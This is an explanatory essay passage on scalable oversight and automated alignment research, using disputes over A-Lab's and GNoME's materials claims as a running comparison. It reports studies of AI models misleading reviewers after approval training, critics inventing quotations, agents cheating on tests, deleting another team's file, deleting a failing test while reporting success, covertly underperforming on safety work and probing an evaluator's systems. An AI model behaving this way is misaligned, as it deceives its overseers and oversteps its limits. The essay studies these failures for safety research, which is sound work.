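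### What happens as the gap grows

None of these results shows how a method performs as the AI system pulls further ahead of its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this with four games. In each game one model, the Guard, tries to catch or correctly judge another, called Houdini after the escape artist:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer by discussion and voting.
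- In debate, a judge tries to pick the right answer after hearing two debaters.
- In backdoor code, an inspector looks for a hidden malicious function in a program.
- In a wargame, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company.

The researchers rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

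1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9%. But a model's skill at a particular game may rise more slowly or quickly than its general ability. Engels and colleagues therefore had many models play one another and, for each role, fitted a line relating skill at the game to general ability, which they measured with a public ranking of chatbots.

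They then estimated the chance of successful oversight when the system is 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability. The calculation allows for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each give a 51% chance overall. With the best number of steps, the estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoor code and 9.4% for the wargame. These estimates generally fell as the gap widened.

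Debate's 51.7% is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by picking a side at random, so the judge's advantage has nearly vanished. The score is much higher than in the other games, but random play almost never wins those.

More encouragingly, stronger debaters were no better at deceiving the judge, while stronger judges did better. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so a stronger judge may simply have known more of the answers. The games also used models that the researchers had told to deceive, which is very different from a model trying to escape oversight on its own.

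The materials disputes fall at the easy end of this range. A-Lab could run experiments faster than chemists but interpreted the results less well, so the overseers were more capable than the system on the question in dispute. Their success is not evidence for or against the estimates for a system far more capable than its overseers.

### Training with a critic

The experiments so far used debate to judge finished answers. Irving and colleagues had proposed it for training AI systems, where a judge's mistakes matter more because the system can learn to exploit them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The judge saw only the solution in one version and also saw a critique of it in the other. A second copy of the model being trained wrote the critique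 and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

Without a critic, the share of correct solutions peaked at 72.6% and then declined, even as the judge's scores kept rising. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the peak without a critic and that result. Staying near the peak may matter more than the higher peak itself, because developers can't tell when to stop training without known answers.

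In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every exchange by writing at length, which the judge tended to favour. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Late in training, the critic rarely confirmed correct solutions, even when instructed to. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution.

Unlike the trained critic, the chemists conceded points, for instance that Mg₃NiO₄ might still form by another route. A chemist who invents a flaw risks embarrassment when other chemists look at the data, while the trained critic lost nothing unless the judge noticed. So we can't infer from the chemists' good conduct how an AI critic trained to win would behave. Kenton and colleagues haven't yet tested their method on questions without a checkable answer, such as many of those in dispute about A-Lab's products.

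### An experiment with A-Lab's patterns

Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI critic would help a non-specialist judge A-Lab's claims. The diffraction data are public, so the experiment is feasible.

Participants would have no training in crystallography. After a short lesson on reading a diffraction pattern, each would see 20 measured patterns, each with a proposed identification and its fitted curve. For each pattern, they would decide whether it supports the claim that the predicted crystal formed and rate their confidence. An answer that the data are inconclusive would count as a no.

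The answer key is the hardest part to produce, because the two sides agree on too few of A-Lab's successes to fill a test. The organisers would need to add patterns from powders that other laboratories have identified by stronger methods, such as neutron or single-crystal measurements, and attach a wrong identification to some of them. Five crystallographers with no part in the dispute would then judge every item separately, without knowing what A-Lab's team or its critics had concluded. The test would keep only the items on which all five agreed. These are likely to be easier than the disputed ones, so the results would probably overstate how well people could judge the real dispute.

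Participants would fall at random into four groups:

| Group | Help provided |
|---|---|
| Unaided | None |
| Advocate | An AI-written argument for the identification |
| Critic | The same argument, plus one AI critique of up to 150 words, which may agree |
| Verdict only | The same argument, plus the critic's verdict without reasons |

The last group tests whether participants evaluate the critic's reasons or simply trust it. If people do as well with a bare verdict as with a full critique, they are relying on trust. For the same purpose, the organisers would replace one critique in five with a false objection that participants could recognise as false, such as a claim that a peak is missing when the pattern plainly has it.

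Each critique should direct the reader to a single check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses reviews in which a person makes a series of small checks and may get some of them wrong. Extra checks catch more false claims, but each one is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If a person performs each check correctly 90% of the time, a true claim has a 90% chance of surviving one check and a 59% chance of surviving five.

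The score would be the average of the share of sound identifications that people accept and the share of unsound ones that they reject. Accepting everything or rejecting everything would score 50%, the same as guessing. Detecting a rise from 55% to 65% with the usual 80% probability would take about 370 independent judgements per group. But one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1, each group needs about 1,080 judgements, or 54 people making 20 each.

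Recent AI models may have read the critique of A-Lab during training and could repeat its conclusions without analysing anything, so at least half of the patterns should be unpublished. The organisers should also test the critic alone first. If it can't tell sound identifications from unsound ones better than the participants can, Elasky's results predict that it won't help, and a failure wouldn't show whether a better critic would.

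The result would support assisted oversight if the critic group scored at least 10 points higher than both the unaided and the advocate groups, did better than the verdict-only group, and rejected most of the false objections. It would count against assisted oversight if a capable critic left people no more accurate than the advocate did, or raised their confidence but not their accuracy. If the critic and verdict-only groups did equally well and both accepted the false objections, the help would be only as trustworthy as the critic.

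The organisers should also report separate scores for patterns like that of Mg₃NiO₄, where one visible peak is enough to decide the answer, and for patterns where the answer depends on small differences in peak height. A gain on only the first kind would support using AI critics for claims that break down into simple checks, but would be evidence against relying on them for the compounds that chemists found hardest to judge.

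## What changes when the producer is optimised to convince

Nobody trained A-Lab to fool the people judging its diffraction patterns. Nobody trained GNoME to fool chemists either. Its network learned to predict energies, and chemists' opinions played no part in the training. But developers train many language models on people's approval, and a system or a person can also mislead reviewers on purpose. Reviewers who do well against one of these kinds of producer may do badly against another.

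### Where the errors end up

GNoME was not optimised to convince its reviewers. The doubtful orderings on its list came from the limits of DFT, and would have been there whether or not chemists were looking for them. Chemists could find these errors because they happened to know a lot about which elements share sites. DeepMind's researchers did want to convince the readers of their paper, but that affected how they described the list much more than which crystals were on it.

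Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's approval. People rate or compare the model's outputs, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Errors that reviewers notice lower the score, so training makes them rarer, but errors that reviewers overlook score as well as correct answers.

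Suppose the A-Lab team had rewarded its software whenever a chemist accepted an identification. The software would probably have stopped claiming ordered crystals like Mg₃NiO₄, where a chemist can see that a peak is missing from the diffraction pattern. The reward would have done much less to stop it claiming ones like Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, where ordering barely changes the pattern. This could happen without the software having any intention to deceive.

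Training against a formula can also shift errors towards ones the formula doesn't detect. This happened with the crystal generator that output magnesium as a new material, though a chemist can recognise that error. When the reward is the reviewers' own approval, training favours errors that those reviewers can't see.

A producer that misleads on purpose can work out what reviewers are likely to check, put the false claim somewhere else, and invent the supporting evidence. It doesn't need to train on the reviewers' ratings to do this.

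### The selection effect in numbers

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that optimising for human approval concentrates errors among the kinds that reviewers are least likely to catch. As an invented example, suppose 10% of a system's outputs contain a type A error, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and another 10% contain a type B error, which they catch 10% of the time. Training on approval could then cut type A errors to 1% of outputs while raising type B errors to 15%.

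| | Share of outputs | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A before training | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| Type B before training | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| **Total before training** | **20%** | **10%** | **10%** |
| Type A after training | 1% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Type B after training | 15% | 1.5% | 13.5% |
| **Total after training** | **16%** | **2.4%** | **13.6%** |

Reviewers now find 76% fewer errors, so the system seems to them to have improved enormously. But the true error rate has fallen only from 20% to 16%, and an output that passes review is more likely to be wrong than before (13.9%, up from 11.1%). Suppose the reviewers had learned from a careful study before training that they catch half of all errors. They would double the 2.4% they now find and estimate a total error rate of 4.8%, when the real rate is 16%.

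Training a system on reviewers' approval can increase type B errors. Reviewers approve 10% of outputs with a type A error and 90% of those with a type B error. If they approve every correct output, replacing a type A error with a correct answer raises the chance of approval by 90 percentage points, replacing it with a type B error raises it by 80, and correcting a type B error raises it by only 10. Approval therefore rewards correct answers most, but when the system can't find one, it can gain almost as much from a wrong answer that looks right.

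Missed errors can also decrease. If type B had stayed at 10%, reviewers would miss errors in 9.1% of outputs, slightly fewer than before. But they would catch only 17% of all errors instead of half, so their findings would still be a poor guide to the errors they missed.

The example assumes that no output contains both types of error. When an output does contain both, reviewers sometimes reject it because of the obvious mistake, which also keeps out the subtle one. Training that removes obvious mistakes also removes this accidental protection.

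Human researchers also want approval and learn what referees overlook. Bowkis and colleagues think the pressure on AI-generated research is stronger, because training optimises it directly for human approval. They expect this to cause problems on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. Where reviewers can reliably recognise a correct answer, training on their approval is much the same as training on correctness.

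### Models trained for approval

In the best-known experiment on this problem, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). In one, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Human reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more if they were right.

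For the first task, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's ratings of similar answers and one based on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, reviewers had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
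|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed after training. The programming results resemble the invented example above. The trained model made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Its faulty programs were also harder to read, and some passed every test the reviewers wrote.

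These results are weaker evidence than they first appear. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that it had cut the stories from an average of around 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) to about 480. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models hadn't seen the story at all, so they could reward an argument that sounded good but couldn't check whether it was true.

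Chandna and colleagues repeated the version of the experiment with general preferences. They gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained near chance, so most of the gain depended on having the full text.

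In their replication, Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human reviews, the other question-answering version or the programming experiment, though they found that the program had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges often lack the full text too, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

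Both results are consistent with training that rewards approval. A model that can't see the relevant part of the story can't learn to be right, so training can only make its arguments more persuasive. With the full story, the model could earn approval by giving the correct answer. Wen's figures are therefore a poor estimate of how much ordinary training misleads people. They are more relevant to questions that neither the system nor its judge can answer, which may include some of the research that developers hope to give to AI agents.

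*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found related effects by comparing a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating for user satisfaction, an increase of 48%. The researchers also counted four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. All four became more common on a benchmark called Marketplace and rose by between 4% and 10% on a test of political neutrality. But a vague or one-sided answer isn't necessarily wrong, so these figures don't measure how many more errors people missed.

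Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which people's preferences tilt the reward, and then the trained model, towards agreement. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an extreme case from April 2025, after an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a user reported feeling like both a "god" and a "prophet", the model called that "incredibly powerful".

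Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in released products. They attribute those cases to feedback from ordinary users, which differs from feedback from reviewers whom developers pay. Users may reward a pleasant reply to their own question, while paid reviewers have less reason to want a particular answer.

Approval and correctness can also diverge when the judge is an AI model, as Kenton and colleagues found when they trained without a debating critic.

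### A study that convinced leading economists

The most useful comparison for a producer optimised to convince is a person who apparently set out to mislead his reviewers. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper on how AI affected materials research. It described 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American company, some of whom received an AI tool for proposing new materials. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more prototypes.

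Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, called the work "fantastic", and the labour economist David Autor said he was "floored". Both taught at MIT and had advised Toner-Rodgers. A witness cited the paper in Congress that month, and Toner-Rodgers submitted it to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading journal.

Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, was the first person known to have questioned whether the study was genuine. He wrote to Acemoglu and Autor on 5 January 2025, according to *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (Dugan and Lahart, 2025). Elkan had led machine-learning teams at Amazon, and the software seemed too good for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two American materials companies with enough scientists, 3M and Corning, and couldn't see why either would keep such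 a success secret. *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI's productivity benefits* (Ha, 2025) describes the person who raised concerns as a computer scientist with experience in materials science.

Evidence then came from outside the university. On 31 January, Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization about the web address corningresearch.com, which somebody could have used to send emails that seemed to come from the company. The organisation found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the address. Corning and 3M later told Dugan and Lahart that neither company had run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers.

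MIT disavowed the paper on 16 May 2025, saying in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It didn't publish the findings of its review, citing student privacy. Toner-Rodgers told other students that he had used real company data, but that after the company tried to withdraw he had faked the agreement allowing him to use it. He didn't respond to Dugan and Lahart, who concluded that he appeared to have invented the whole study.

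On the day of MIT's statement, a materials scientist described the disputed paper's technical warning signs in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* (2025). The paper claimed to measure how closely each new material's atomic structure resembled those of known materials, a calculation that is difficult even for specialists. It also put metals, polymers and other very different materials on one scale without explaining how, and the resulting graph looked suspiciously like one from a study of drugs. Its measure of quality compared each material with numerical targets, although companies often care more about durability, cost and ease of manufacture, which are hard to quantify.

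An economist would have had little reason to notice these problems, because the parts economists know how to check looked excellent. The statistical results were clear in every category, and one graph was "every economist's dream". The weakest material was in the appendices, on a subject most readers didn't know, so reviewers who were good at finding economic errors were in effect reading a paper full of type B errors.

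But knowledge of materials wasn't enough either. In December 2024 Robert Palgrave, who had started the criticism of A-Lab, questioned how the paper defined a novel material but didn't conclude that the data were false. The list in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* was written with hindsight, since its author hadn't read the paper until its collapse. Elkan's decisive step was to use information from outside the paper, about companies, to ask whether the experiment could have happened at all.

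Palgrave and his colleagues could test A-Lab's claims because the A-Lab team had published its diffraction patterns. Toner-Rodgers's readers had no raw data from the company. Some of his mentors might have noticed changes between drafts, since the reported number of research teams fell from 421 in April 2024 to 221 in September. But someone inventing data can correct an inconsistency like that, whereas Toner-Rodgers did not control the records of Corning and the domain registrar.

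The case shows that distinguished reviewers can miss a fraud for months. Toner-Rodgers first presented the work, with Acemoglu in the audience, seven months before Elkan's email. The case can't show how often deliberate deception succeeds, because successful frauds don't appear in the record.

### How often current models cheat

Researchers now regularly measure whether AI agents fake success. Some agents fool an automatic scoring program, and others mislead their users directly by giving a false report of what they did.

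In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One benchmark records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

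| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between neighbouring models in the table may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table.

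Rates can be much higher when honest success is impossible. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from system cards, the reports developers publish about their own models. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. Both models are older than most in the table, and the tests were different, so the figures don't show a trend. They do fit the idea that systems favour apparent success most strongly when real success is impossible.

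In real use, serious cases seem to be rarer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to review about 8,600 sessions of people working with coding agents. It found severe overselling, meaning flagrant or consequential false impressions of success, in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. The two groups used different mixes of models and tasks, so it isn't clear why the rates differ. At 1.8%, a company that ran 10,000 sessions a month would have 180 severe cases.

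One agent had to update a set of software tests, and it deleted a test that it couldn't get to work. Its written reasoning mentioned the deletion, but the summary for the user listed the tests as converted, with a green tick.

None of these figures directly measures the selection effect. That would require counting both the errors reviewers catch and the errors they miss. The figures also do not show that cheating inevitably grows with ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear relationship between the two in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal.

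### Is the misbehaviour easy to detect?

Much of this behaviour is clumsy, which is one reason for optimism. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and that misbehaving models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. AISI reports that, in a test its staff had accidentally made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems and set off a security alert.

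AISI's wider results support this view only in part. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates between 9.1% and 14.1% for four of the models, over 475 runs each. The institute often caught the cheating by reading transcripts and using an AI monitor, and it knows of no undetected case in its published results. But two simpler methods were unreliable. The models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time when staff asked about their actions, and they often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

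A more careful search in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found far more cheating than earlier audits had reported. The paper also found that instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating but changed its form. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this.

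A detector that works on crude cases may also fail on subtler ones. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a simple program that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probe separated good outputs from bad almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the models that had learned from approval. The problems with Wen's question-answering experiment make this result less certain, but it is a reason not to test detectors only on faults that researchers have planted.

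Clumsy cases are the easiest to find, so the clumsiness of known cases is weak evidence about the rest. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds for this reason. Detection is also easier in its tests, because the examiners write the rules and can read a record of everything the agent did. A reviewer judging whether an experiment supports a broad conclusion may have no rule to check it against.

Developers could check whether errors have really become less common by having experts examine a random sample of outputs far more thoroughly than ordinary reviewers do. In the invented example, reviewers find 76% fewer errors after training. A thorough audit of 100 outputs would find about five errors if the total had fallen by the same proportion, but about 16 if training had mostly made errors harder for reviewers to find. That difference is large enough to notice even in a sample of 100.

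The auditors would need more time, better instruments or different knowledge than the reviewers whose approval shaped the system, or they would miss the same errors. Developers would also have to keep the audit results out of training. Otherwise the system could learn what the auditors look for, and the next audit would have the same weakness as the reviews it was meant to check.

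## Fields with and without a test that can settle the matter

Even an auditor who knows more than the first reviewers gives an opinion that other experts may dispute. Some fields also have a test that doesn't depend on opinion. The table orders four kinds of work by how much such a test can settle, from most to least.

| Kind of work | Arbiter | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A program that checks every step of a proof | Whether the formal statement says what its author meant |
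| Laboratory science | A measurement that others can repeat | Whether the measurement can separate the rival explanations |
| Improving a score | A benchmark | Whether a higher score brings what people wanted |
| Judging the safety of a more capable AI system | No test that is both safe and in time | Nearly everything |

### What a proof checker guarantees

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two other papers used.

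About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the program, points out that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. This is only weak evidence for proof checking, because the three shared one error, and a single random error would have had a 55% chance of landing among the manuscripts without code.

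The better reason to trust a checked proof is how the checking works. An ordinary proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, and a computer checks each step. A tired referee can miss a wrong minus sign, but Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones.

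Until recently, formal proof was too slow for everyday use. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human work, according to Hales. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

The checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that this statement is the intended theorem. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would never accept a proof of it.

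A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. If someone accidentally adds a condition that no numbers can satisfy, the statement becomes trivially true, and Lean will correctly accept a proof of it even though that proof doesn't establish the intended result.

An expert can spot such a slip in a one-line statement, but some statements depend on far more code. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines because Lean's standard library doesn't yet contain the necessary definitions. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena reports meeting nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases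 on the list. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because most mistakes in the definitions would have made the statement false.

The OpenAI release shows a simpler gap. Of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in the code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered everything, and Xena sees no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail. But a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main result whenever a paper came with Lean code would be wrong for about one in eight of these results.

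Someone also has to run the code. When Anthropic asked Xena to examine the Fermat proof, an ordinary computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Reviewers must also check that the code adds no assumptions of its own, because Lean lets users declare axioms without proving them. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept a false statement. A second checker, written independently, offers some protection because it is unlikely to have the same fault.

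These checks are much easier than reading the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a reviewer who trusts Lean and its standard library can let Lean check the 13 million lines and carefully read only one. It doesn't matter how persuasive the AI system is or how strange its reasoning. But Lean can't check whether a theorem is new or worth proving, and novelty and usefulness were two of the main things chemists disputed about GNoME.

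### When the instrument can't see the difference

An experiment can settle a dispute only if the rival explanations predict different results. For A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄, ordering would have produced a diffraction peak that was missing. For some of the laboratory's lead–antimony oxides, the rival explanations predicted practically the same results.

A-Lab reported five of these oxides, which belong to a family called pyrochlores. In each, another metal replaces some of the antimony, and the question is whether the two metals have separate sites or share them at random. Indium, tin and antimony are even harder to tell apart with X-rays in these oxides than as neutral atoms, because their charges of +3, +4 and +5 leave each with 46 electrons.

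Leeman and colleagues also put hafnium among the metals that X-rays can hardly distinguish from antimony. This seems mistaken, because a hafnium ion in these oxides has 68 electrons, 22 more than an antimony ion. A zirconium ion has 36 and an iron ion has 23. X-rays should therefore be able to provide some evidence about ordering in three of the five compounds, although A-Lab's eight-minute scans may have been too short to record it.

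For the indium and tin compounds, neutron diffraction is the obvious next measurement. In standard tables, tin scatters neutrons about 12% more strongly than antimony does, and indium about 27% less strongly. Neutrons also locate oxygen well, whereas X-rays scatter mostly from the heavy lead atoms beside it. If the metals were ordered, the oxygen atoms between them would probably shift slightly, which would be a second clue.

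Indium absorbs many neutrons, so a neutron measurement would take longer. An alternative is resonant X-ray diffraction, in which researchers tune the X-rays close to the energy at which one element absorbs them. This changes how strongly that element scatters the X-rays and barely affects how the others do. Either method could reveal an ordering that A-Lab's instrument would miss.

Tests that can settle the matter exist, but they are expensive. Neutron diffraction needs a reactor or a large accelerator, and resonant diffraction needs a synchrotron, while A-Lab can run its own X-ray scan on every sample. A laboratory that makes dozens of claims in a few weeks could send a random selection of samples for stronger testing and limit its claims about the rest.

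A good measurement can show that a compound exists, but a failed synthesis doesn't show that nobody can make it. Proof checkers have a similar limit, since a theorem can be true even if Lean rejects a proof of it.

### Three kinds of research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, they check whether a precise measure has improved, such as how well a model predicts text. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data. These questions are less precise, but experiments and mathematics have helped scientists agree on a great deal. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much writing about the future, people can only think about a claim and argue over it.

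A claim can take deep thought without being conceptual in this sense. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. A claim can also move from one group to another. Researchers once discussed deceptive AI systems only in theory, but they can now test some of those ideas experimentally.

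In the A-Lab dispute, neutron measurements could show where the indium atoms are, but no measurement can settle whether a disordered version of the target should count as a success.

Much research on AI safety looks like normal science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that AI systems can help with it. Experiments on AI models are quick, and researchers can examine a model's inner workings far more easily than a brain's. He is more worried about work such as identifying new dangers or combining many results into a judgement about risk. People have a poor record of evaluating such work and still disagree about much of it after long argument.

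### Why a safety judgement is hard to check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes the case for pessimism in more detail. Bowkis and colleagues consider a company that uses its current AI agents to study whether the next, more capable system is safe. The research produces an estimate of the probability that the new system isn't scheming. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents themselves aren't scheming.

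*Automated alignment is harder than you think* starts from the danger of directly testing how an AI system behaves when it could do serious harm. Researchers have to use proxies instead, such as the system's answers on an honesty test or patterns in its internal activity, and someone then has to judge how well the results predict its behaviour in real use. The paper calls a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when people's judgement is systematically wrong, because training an AI on that judgement or using it to review the AI's work won't remove the error.

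Chemists could check their proxy, energy above the hull, by making some of the predicted compounds. An AI company can test its safety measures on weaker systems, but the results may not hold for the stronger one.

The next premise is about how to combine test results. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system is scheming, and researchers run ten tests on it. A system that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the system passes all ten and the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100.

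Now suppose that all ten tests depend on the same assumption about how AI systems behave. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the assumption is wrong, in which case a scheming system passes every time. After ten passes, the chance that the system is scheming is about 2.5%, or 100 times higher than in the first calculation. A thousand more tests of the same kind would hardly help, because the figure can't fall below about 2.4%.

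These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-run research to contain many such links, because copies of one model have the same training and may make the same mistakes. Human reviewers share biases too. Some links will be obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, but others will be unknown. Each of ten papers could be sound and include an honest estimate of its uncertainty, and the company could still be far too confident when it combines them.

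Science usually recovers from mistakes like these. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether, until an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon it. The mistake slowed their work but did no lasting harm. The argument's last premise is that a company may not get a second attempt if it releases a dangerous AI system after mistakenly judging it safe.

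This premise is the most open to dispute. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about how dangerous a misaligned superintelligence would be. If a flawed system first caused small, visible problems, developers could withdraw it and learn from the mistake, much as the A-Lab team corrected its paper. Gradual release under close monitoring would make that more likely. The argument is strongest for a system that behaves well until it can do irreversible damage. Even without that assumption, the first two premises show why a large body of favourable research may be much weaker evidence than it looks.

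### Progress on tasks with a score

There is also reason for hope, because scientists have repeatedly made discoveries without a supervisor who already knew the answers. They often relied on outcomes, such as whether a treatment cured patients or a theory predicted the result of an experiment. Developers could likewise train AI systems on outcomes without understanding every idea that led to a success.

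This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a reviewer must know more than the system. But it works only where outcomes arrive in time, and fields like philosophy mostly lack them. Rewarding outcomes also doesn't reward openness. A company can profit from a discovery without telling anyone how it works, and an AI system could likewise learn to get results without learning to explain them truthfully.

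Two experiments at Anthropic show what AI agents can do for safety research when their results can be scored. In the first, from April 2026, a weak model taught a stronger one, as a small-scale version of people overseeing a system more capable than themselves. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) scores the result by the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovers. The score is 0 if the stronger model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it possibly could.

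Two human researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings with each other.

The experiment used chat tasks. On tasks the agents hadn't seen, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics and made coding results worse. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, although that was a single early trial.

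Some agents also exploited the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it and ignore the teacher. Another was supposed to get a model to predict whether programs were correct, but ran the programs against tests instead. The researchers found and disqualified these entries.

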